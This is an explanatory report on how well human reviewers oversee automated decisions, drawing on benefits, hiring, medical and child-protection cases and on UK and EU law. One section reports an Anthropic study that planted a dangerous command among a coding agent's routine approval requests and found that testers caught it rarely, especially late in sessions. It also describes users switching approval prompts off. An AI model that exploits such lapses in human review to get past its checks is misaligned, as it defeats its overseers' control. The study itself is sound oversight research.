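# Human oversight of automated decisions made in a single pass

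## What a single-pass decision is and what its reviewer lacks

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight roughly as at least one person monitoring what an automated system decides, evaluating those decisions and being able to step in to change them. Organisations use such oversight when software decides on benefits, credit, job applications or medical findings. How well it works depends a good deal on the kind of system. Someone who works with a chatbot can question it, correct it and notice when an answer looks odd. Much automated decision-making gives no such opportunity, because the system takes in a case, issues a decision and moves on to the next case.

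A *single-pass decision* is a decision that an automated system produces in one step from a fixed input, with no conversation before the decision takes effect. The phrase is not an established term. The nearest legal category is the "solely automated" decision, which *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, defines by the absence of meaningful human involvement. If a person reviews a single-pass decision thoroughly before it takes effect, it is no longer solely automated in law, but the system still produced it in one step, and the reviewer still has only the file to work from.

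### Three examples

In a benefit claim, for example, the claimant fills in a form, and the benefits office's system compares the declared income with payroll records, applies the eligibility rules and issues a refusal. If the payroll record comes from a job the claimant has since left, nothing in the process prompts anyone to ask about it. A caseworker may see the refusal before the letter goes out, but has only the information the system received.

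Recruitment software works in much the same way. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that scores each candidate's written answers red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every score and answer, and is told in training to review them all. In practice the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

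The third example is a document that a language model labels in response to one prompt. In 2025 Justin Fox, a member of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 humanities grants. The American Council of Learned Societies sued over the cancelled grants and published the prompt. It began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, as Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The judge, Colleen McMahon, rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for the classifications. She also found the prompts ill-defined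 and short of context, according to the Miami Herald. The procedure had no step for asking the obvious follow-up question, "related how?"

### What a live exchange provides

A *live exchange* is back-and-forth with a system while it works. A person can ask follow-up questions, correct the system, notice oddities and hesitation, and supply missing facts, and the same person returns to the case several times. A hearing offers the same opportunities between people, and benefit appeals give some idea of how much they help.

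New York City used to end welfare payments after an official had reviewed the file and any written statement from the recipient. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that recipients must be able to speak to the decision maker in person. The majority reasoned that recipients cannot adapt a written statement to what the decision maker seems to find important, and that writing is a poor basis for judging whether someone is telling the truth. It also rejected having the caseworker speak for the recipient, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts used to justify stopping payment.

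Recent figures support this. In Northern Ireland, between April 2025 and March 2026, benefit appeals succeeded 58.2% of the time at oral hearings and 25.2% of the time on paper, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*. We can't attribute the whole gap to conversation, because appellants choose the type of hearing, and those who attend may have stronger cases or better help. But the gap also appears within individual benefits, so the mix of benefits under appeal doesn't fully explain it. In the counts that Law Centre NI (2026) obtained from the Appeals Service, 67% of decided oral appeals over Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, succeeded, compared with 42% of those decided on paper. For Universal Credit, the rates were 44% and 14%.

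A reviewer might be able to correct more than half of wrong decisions from the file alone. The UK government publishes the main reason tribunals overturned its Personal Independence Payment decisions, and Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, a copy of one ministerial answer, gives the figures for January to September 2023. Tribunals reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in 17,500 cases, found oral evidence persuasive in 11,800, and relied on new written evidence in only 300. Another 2,000 were classed as "other". In about 55% of the overturned decisions, then, the file already contained the material for a better decision. A reviewer who only read the file would probably miss the 37% overturned mainly because of oral evidence. The advice site Benefits and Work, whose analysis appears in Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence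 DWP already*, argues that even these cases seldom involved new evidence, and that the tribunal instead asked detailed questions and got detailed, credible answers.

These proportions need some caution, because a tribunal that recorded "same facts" may still have met the claimant, and because the split has changed a lot over time. In 2016, oral evidence accounted for 22,900 overturned decisions and a fresh reading of the same facts for only 7,700.

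Hesitation is harder to quantify, but it can show when a claimant pauses or when a chatbot contradicts itself after a user asks the same thing twice. A single-pass refusal looks the same whether the case was clear or close, unless the designers expose some measure of confidence. Repeated contact matters because understanding a case takes time, and a reviewer opens each file with no prior exposure to it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

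Each of these has a partial replacement. *Routing* is the rule that sends some cases to a person and lets the others through. A *decision log* records what the system received, what it produced and what people then did. A *second reviewer* is another person or system that checks the same case. An *audit sample* is a set of finished decisions, chosen by a stated rule, that someone decides again to estimate how many were wrong.

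| A live exchange gives | Nearest replacement | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | A case file that sets the evidence beside each ground for the decision | Answers that no document contains |
| Visible hesitation | Routing on low confidence or on records that conflict | Cases where the system is confident and wrong |
| A chance to supply missing facts | A call or letter before a refusal takes effect | People who don't reply, and gaps nobody suspects |
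| Repeated contact with the case | A decision log, a second reviewer and audit samples | One person's growing feel for one case |

The UK benefits department already uses one of these, giving its decision makers extra time to contact claimants where further evidence might support the claim, as another answer on Parallel Parliament explains. A system can register high uncertainty and still issue its decision, so routing cases by confidence requires somebody to build a mechanism that hands the case over, as the EDPS points out.

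### Why reviewers approve

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI, separates three things that discussions of oversight tend to treat as one: a structural cause, a behaviour and an institutional pattern.

Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about process plants and flight decks, identified the structural cause. She argued that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor the machine, which she called "an impossible task". Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the knowledge needed to spot a fault when they don't use it. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact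 criteria, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look "acceptable". And if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear whose answer should stand when the operator and the computer differ.

Not all of it carries over to an office, where a benefit claim, unlike a reactor, can wait fifteen minutes. Offices also install software because it is fast or cheap, and then a person who takes time over one file may well do better than the system. But the question of whose answer should stand still applies. Someone who gets 5 cases in 100 wrong when reading alone will add errors by simply replacing the decisions of a system that gets 2 in 100 wrong. Review helps when the person and the system make mistakes on different cases, and when a disagreement makes somebody look harder. Errors are rare in offices too, and better systems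 make the problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates the irony for current AI by saying that oversight matters most in rare cases that demand familiarity and skill, which are the cases automation leaves people least prepared to handle.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. In a benefits office, a reviewer might confirm a wrong refusal, or overlook an ineligible claim because no warning appeared beside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two general reasons why people follow bad advice: they overlook signs that something is wrong, or they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. A liking for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor of automation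 bias. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

*Rubber-stamping* is an institutional pattern in which reviewers approve decisions without judging them. Automation bias can cause it, but so can pressures such as production targets, which may lead reviewers to approve decisions even when they distrust the machine. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating each debt notice, but according to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review because management rewarded volume. In Poland, advisers in the public employment service could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

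*Blind review*, in which a person judges the case before seeing the machine's decision, is a remedy for automation bias. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites evidence that requiring people to decide first reduces over-reliance, although they prefer designs without this requirement. Blind review will not do much for a reviewer who has three minutes per case and a manager who dislikes overrides.

### The gate and the switch

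Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test for classifying a person's role in an automated decision. The test is whether the system would still produce a decision if the person were removed. If it would not, the person is a "gate", which is how they define *human in the loop*. This is the role of someone whose approval the system needs before it acts. If the system would still produce a decision, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is a "switch", or *human on the loop*. An example is a system that acts unless someone vetoes within a minute. An older scale of automation levels treats these two arrangements as neighbouring steps, though the person's role differs in kind.

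Someone whose signature is required is a gate, even if signing is routine. Switches act at different times. A supervisor may stop a decision before it takes effect. Reviewing a batch held overnight still counts as this kind of oversight, because the supervisor can intervene in time, however long the wait. An auditor who reads last month's decisions can only change how the system handles later ones. Someone who sets limits in advance, such as barring the system from refusing any claim with conflicting income records, shapes all the decisions without seeing any of them.

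An inattentive reviewer lets decisions go out unchecked in either role. This is visible when the reviewer acts as a switch, but a reviewer acting as a gate still signs each decision, which makes it look checked.

Baum and Laux conclude that a person who clicks "approve" every time without judging is in the loop but is not an overseer, and that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They argue the second point from definitions and do not measure it. They also don't establish how a good switch compares with a gate who has the time and authority to judge. They allow that one person may have to fill both roles, but running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it, so they suggest placing an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

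### An invented office, and three rates

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that decides 10,000 claims a month. A decision counts as wrong if a careful official with all the facts would have decided the other way.

| | Decisions a month | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,000 | 120 | 4.0% |
| Approvals | 7,000 | 80 | 1.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

A real office has to estimate its own middle column. The two kinds of error also come to light differently, because only people whose claims were wrongly refused have a reason to complain.

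A *reviewer* is anyone whose job is to check an automated decision and who is able to change it, whether as a gate or as a switch. Three rates describe what reviewers do:

- catch rate = wrong decisions the reviewer identifies as wrong ÷ wrong decisions put before the reviewer
- miss rate = 1 − catch rate
- override rate = decisions the reviewer changes ÷ all decisions reviewed

Say the office's reviewers look at all 10,000 decisions and change 80 of the 200 wrong ones and 50 of the right ones. Their catch rate is 40%, their miss rate is 60% and their override rate is 130 in 10,000, or 1.3%. Reviewers who changed 130 decisions at random would have the same override rate, but on average they would change only 2.6 of the wrong decisions, a catch rate of 1.3%. Perfect reviewers would change only the 200 wrong decisions, an override rate of just 2%.

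An override rate therefore means little unless one knows how often the system is wrong. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Police may have been rightly agreeing with a good tool or rubber-stamping its recommendations, and one cannot tell which from the 95% alone. One could tell from the catch rate, but calculating it requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

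The office has 500 reviewer hours a month for 10,000 decisions, which is 3 minutes a case. A careful reading, in which the reviewer goes through the evidence and forms a judgement, takes 15 minutes, so reading every case carefully would take 2,500 hours. In 500 hours, reviewers can read 2,000 cases carefully, but then nobody looks at the other 8,000.

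## How often people who approve automated decisions catch the errors

Most researchers who measure how often reviewers catch errors plant the errors themselves, but a few have studied errors that a working system made. Directly measured rates range from about 5% to about 45%, depending on the task, the reviewer's experience and how many items the reviewer has already approved in the same sitting.

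### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest of these measurements comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode the user has to approve them first. The user can converse with the agent, but each approval request resembles a single-pass decision because it consists of one command and a yes-or-no choice.

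For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

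Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points. Testers who saw the command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the average whether one tester in seven reads every request or all of them read about one request in seven. The difference matters to an employer because better selection or training might fix the first problem but probably not the second. The decline over a session is also measured by comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the experimenters chose when to make the swap, so part of the drop may arise because people who get through 50 requests differ from those who don't, for example by clicking faster. Habit still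 seems the most likely explanation for most of the drop.

The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. Testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, since it was replacing these requests with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. On the other hand, the planted command was meant to be obvious, so people may be less likely to catch a wrong benefit refusal, which is usually harder to spot.

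In real use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans it submits before starting a task. Most commands are safe and should be approved, so the 3% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different feature, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans. But the same group of users that approves nearly every command does reject many plans, when they can see the whole task at once and have a reason to care about the outcome.

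Many users have also reduced the number of approval requests they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off. Caseworkers can't turn off their queue, but they can get the same effect by approving cases without reading them.

If the reviewers in the invented benefits office caught 13.6% of errors, they would find 27 of the month's 200 wrong decisions, not the 80 assumed earlier. At 5%, they would find 10. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case would pass the fiftieth after two and a half hours, well within a working day. But nobody has shown that these rates apply to this kind of work, and reviewing a file for three minutes involves much more than clicking a button.

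### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers had measured similar effects some years earlier. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

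| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was a simulation. The radiologists also never rated the images unaided, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got right by themselves.

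In July 2026, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham reported how well people read mammograms with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers first worked alone, then read cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the tool missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. The test set contained only 14 such cases, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

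When the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool and 21% without it. A false mark gives the reader a spot to examine, whereas a missed cancer has no mark. Eye tracking fits this explanation, although the difference was small. Readers fixated on the missed cancers 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. Something similar may happen in the benefits office, where a wrong refusal comes with a stated reason that the reviewer can check, but a wrong approval comes with no warning.

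False alarms can mislead inexperienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in 7 of 30 when the screen showed false AI findings. Very experienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false findings.

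*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial that tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. Researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to get the model's original recommendations. The other half got recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases.

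Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.4 points, or 18.3 after adjustment.

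If those averages cover all six cases equally, and the whole loss came from the three with errors, then the raw loss on those three was about 29 points, and the doctors would still have diagnosed roughly 62% of them correctly. That is much better than the radiologists did, but the doctors had more than twelve minutes a case, close to the fifteen that a careful reading takes in the benefits office. The 62% also isn't a catch rate, because it includes doctors who never looked at the advice. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

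The comparison group also had good advice on every case, so the gap reflects both the help that the other doctors lost and the errors they made because wrong answers misled them. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to remove the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) has since tested a remedy on the doctor's screen.

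### Professionals who override often, but not in the right places

Reviewers can also fail even when they often disagree with the machine. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

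The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a borrowed sum to pay back after it had tripled in value. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

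Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI every time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, but its biases still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the disadvantage for men but not the one for Italians. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, the professionals' choices shifted against women and Italians. Its influence on each choice was weak, but it was enough to reverse the overall gender bias.

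This experiment doesn't yield a catch rate, because no choice between two applicants counts as wrong. It does give another reason to distrust override rates. An office might assume that reviewers who override often are exercising judgement, when they may be applying their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override and said that they rarely learned whether a decision turned out well.

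Other hiring research suggests the opposite. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI recommendations. Norton (2026) reports that people followed biased advice 90% of the time, in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The qualified candidates in the Washington experiment had equal credentials, so participants had no reason in the file to disagree with the AI. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had views about all three. That difference may account for some of the gap between the results.

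### What stopped reviewers in Poland and Australia

In these experiments, reviewers were free to disagree and could usually see the evidence, so their errors came mainly from inattention, misplaced trust or poor judgement. Reviewers in real offices face other obstacles.

Poland's job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Software scored each person on 24 data points and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Early statistics suggest that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 profiles, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

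In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Since staff think so little of the tool, automation bias is an unlikely explanation for why they accept 99% of its results. AlgorithmWatch points instead to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, notes that the rules also made it difficult to move a person to another profile.

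In many offices the computer's profile was final, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment, and some clerks adjusted it to suit what the job seeker wanted. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, concluded that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee it. The government moved to abolish the system after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis in 2018.

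Australia's Robodebt system had a different fault, in its calculation. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the system divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the two figures differed, it raised a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system divides the yearly total by 26 and finds A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits. Someone who really did earn A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same yearly total. A member of staff could tell the two people apart using payslips or bank statements, but not from the total, however long they studied it.

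About 526,000 people received debt notices under Robodebt. Managers rewarded volume, and the software left little room to act on doubts. The Royal Commission called the automation "extremely rigid", with no ability to depart from defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals caught the error and rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals. The government still kept the scheme going. It stopped raising debts solely by averaging only in November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Staff already had formal responsibility for validating the notices, and another person with the same yearly total would have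 had no better basis for refusing one. It therefore seems too simple to take the Commission's key message to be that "There should have been a human in the loop", as lawyer Raymond Sun did, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

The two cases involve four separate causes, and each calls for a different change.

| Cause | What happened | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
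| Workload | Polish clerks lacked time to consider profiles | Fewer cases for each clerk, or more minutes per case |
| Targets | Robodebt managers rewarded volume | How managers judge staff |
| Lack of authority | Polish clerks feared their supervisors; Robodebt's software allowed few departures | Protection for staff who override, and software that accepts the change |
| Lack of evidence | A yearly total concealed when people had earned the money | Income records for each fortnight |

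An extra ten minutes would not have removed a Polish clerk's fear of a supervisor. A Robodebt officer with the power to cancel debts would still have needed a way to tell which ones were false. Outside experts can also lack authority. The EDPS notes that when England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

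### Reviewers who improved the result

Some reviewers do correct a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child maltreatment needs an investigation. From 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. A technical fault fed wrong inputs into the calculation and gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done.

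Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The findings supported their choices, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation of a family at the top of the scale. They skipped the investigation for 34% of all the families that the software placed there and 43% of those it placed there by mistake, so they were only slightly able to tell wrong scores from right ones.

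De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the workers' access to the original call and the administrative records, which let them see the correct information even when the score used a wrong input. The workers also had time to look, the freedom to disagree, and experience making these decisions before the software arrived. The researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions, so they can't say how much each one mattered. They also ask whether people who learn the job with the score on the screen would do as well.

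A randomised trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence that people and software can work well together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families came to the attention of a county's child protection service. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score based on past records. Children in those households later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

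The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. Access to the score seems to have changed what they discussed. Their notes more often mentioned siblings or custody, and what was new or urgent in a family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score reduced the work of piecing together a family's history, which let the teams focus more on the current allegation.

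These teams differed from someone approving a finished decision in several ways. The workers always had the current allegation, which the software lacked. About five people discussed each case, and they heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. The score was just a number, with no decision attached for them to approve. The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't, so it shows that the software helped people. The claim that people improved on the software depends on Grimon and Mills' simulations, because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone.

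The reviewer in the benefits office, by contrast, has the same file that the system used. Access to payroll queries, earlier correspondence or the claimant's telephone number would bring the reviewer closer to the position of the child protection workers.

Extra information and the authority to use it don't guarantee better decisions. At Sweden's public employment service, caseworkers meet job seekers remotely and can override an algorithm's recommendation about who should join a support programme. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used the near-random allocation of job seekers to caseworkers to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. The programmes are meant for people who would struggle to find work alone, so they should leave out those who would find jobs anyway. Among job seekers left to search on their own, the employment rate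 was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure, and overriding it also lowered employment overall.

Poor prediction doesn't seem to explain all of this. When caseworkers overrode a recommendation because they thought someone had a good chance of finding work, their selections did better than random assignment. Rambjer infers that many of the other overrides served the caseworkers' own aims, beyond directing help to those at greatest risk of unemployment.

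## Deciding whether a person must judge every case

Adding a person doesn't always improve a decision, as the Swedish figures show. A designer therefore has to choose between having somebody judge every case before the decision takes effect and letting the system decide, with the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. The invented benefits office has only a fifth of the hours it would need to judge every case carefully. Employers in a similar position often have a manager glance at each case and count that as human involvement. Regulators and legislators have started to write rules against this, though they disagree about what the person has to do.

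### The UK test

In UK data protection law, special provisions apply when a system makes a decision about a person without *meaningful human involvement* and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Meaningful human involvement is the legal test for whether someone took a real part in the decision. Granting a benefit has a legal effect, as does refusing one, so the provisions can cover all 10,000 of the office's monthly decisions.

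Draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), contains five criteria. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

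The ICO expects the person to apply these criteria to every decision. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. If the benefits office read 2,000 cases carefully and nobody looked at the other 8,000, those 8,000 would still be solely automated decisions.

The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats these decisions as solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. But an HR manager is meaningfully involved if they review the records from an automated clocking-in system and then decide to warn an employee about lateness.

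Both a gate and a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms, could pass this test, but only if a person assesses the case. A supervisor who could have vetoed a refusal overnight but never opened the file would fail it.

The guidance was still open for consultation when the ICO published its findings on recruitment, so an organisation should check whether a final version has replaced it. The central requirement is less likely to change, because Parliament has written "meaningful human involvement" into Article 22A of the UK GDPR.

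### Why the "red" rejections counted as automated

Most of the employers the ICO examined believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand, which the employers took to be meaningful involvement. The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

The ICO classed the "red" rejections in the earlier example as solely automated because the manager rubber-stamped them. So one recruitment round may produce a human decision for the successful candidate and an automated one for a rejected candidate, even though the same manager clicked the button for both.

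The ICO contrasts this with a meaningfully involved recruiter, who goes through every score, profile and set of answers, weighs them alongside other material such as CVs, and then decides. Meaningful involvement depends on what the person does with each file, which a job description or a training slide cannot establish. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications to review.

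Some organisations don't claim any human involvement. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Fully automated rejection can be lawful. The ICO tells employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

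Article 22C of the UK GDPR sets out those safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A refused claimant who uses these rights can supply facts missing from the file. This restores a little of the live exchange, but only after the refusal and only for people who respond.

Automation isn't available for every case, either. The ICO explains that an organisation needs one of three justifications to automate a decision based even partly on "special category" data, such as health records: explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, or a law that requires or authorises it. With a contract or a law, the organisation must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. An office that decides disability claims would have to settle whether it may automate those decisions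 before it considered how many reviewers to hire.

### Uber and the European rule

The UK provisions derive from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is more restrictive. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, except when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least offer human intervention and a chance to comment on and contest the decision.

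In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules. The case began in 2020 with a complaint from a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement from the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts with no human intervention, suspending some temporarily when it suspected fraud and deactivating others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. Drivers can't take rides or earn money without an account.

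Uber plans to appeal the fine, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, although the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

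The two sides disagree about what happened in the permanent deactivations, and records of who reviewed each account could settle this. Uber's point about brief suspensions is weaker, because a driver loses income as soon as the account closes, and a review the next day comes too late to prevent the lost shift. A suspension's short length might still matter in deciding whether its effect was significant or how large the fine should be.

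The authority found no human intervention, so the case doesn't establish how thorough a review has to be. If Uber had hired clerks to approve each suspension in five seconds, the authority would have had to decide whether this counted as human intervention.

### Two provisions of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with how reviewers work, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, including recruitment tools. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply these systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is modest, since even 20 hours of AI training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from flawed advice.

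Article 14(5) is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. The requirement doesn't cover benefit claims or job applications.

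These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment tools. An organisation should therefore check the timetable in force before planning around either date.

The requirements in Article 14 fall mainly on the company that provides the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a compliance checklist. They found, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, that a provider building its product on another company's language model may not get the technical information it needs, and the employer using the product may then struggle to oversee it.

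### Colorado's presumption

Under the UK and EU rules, an organisation can argue that a person made the decision, and it is then up to the regulator to find evidence against that claim, as the ICO did. Colorado's new rules require the employer to prove more.

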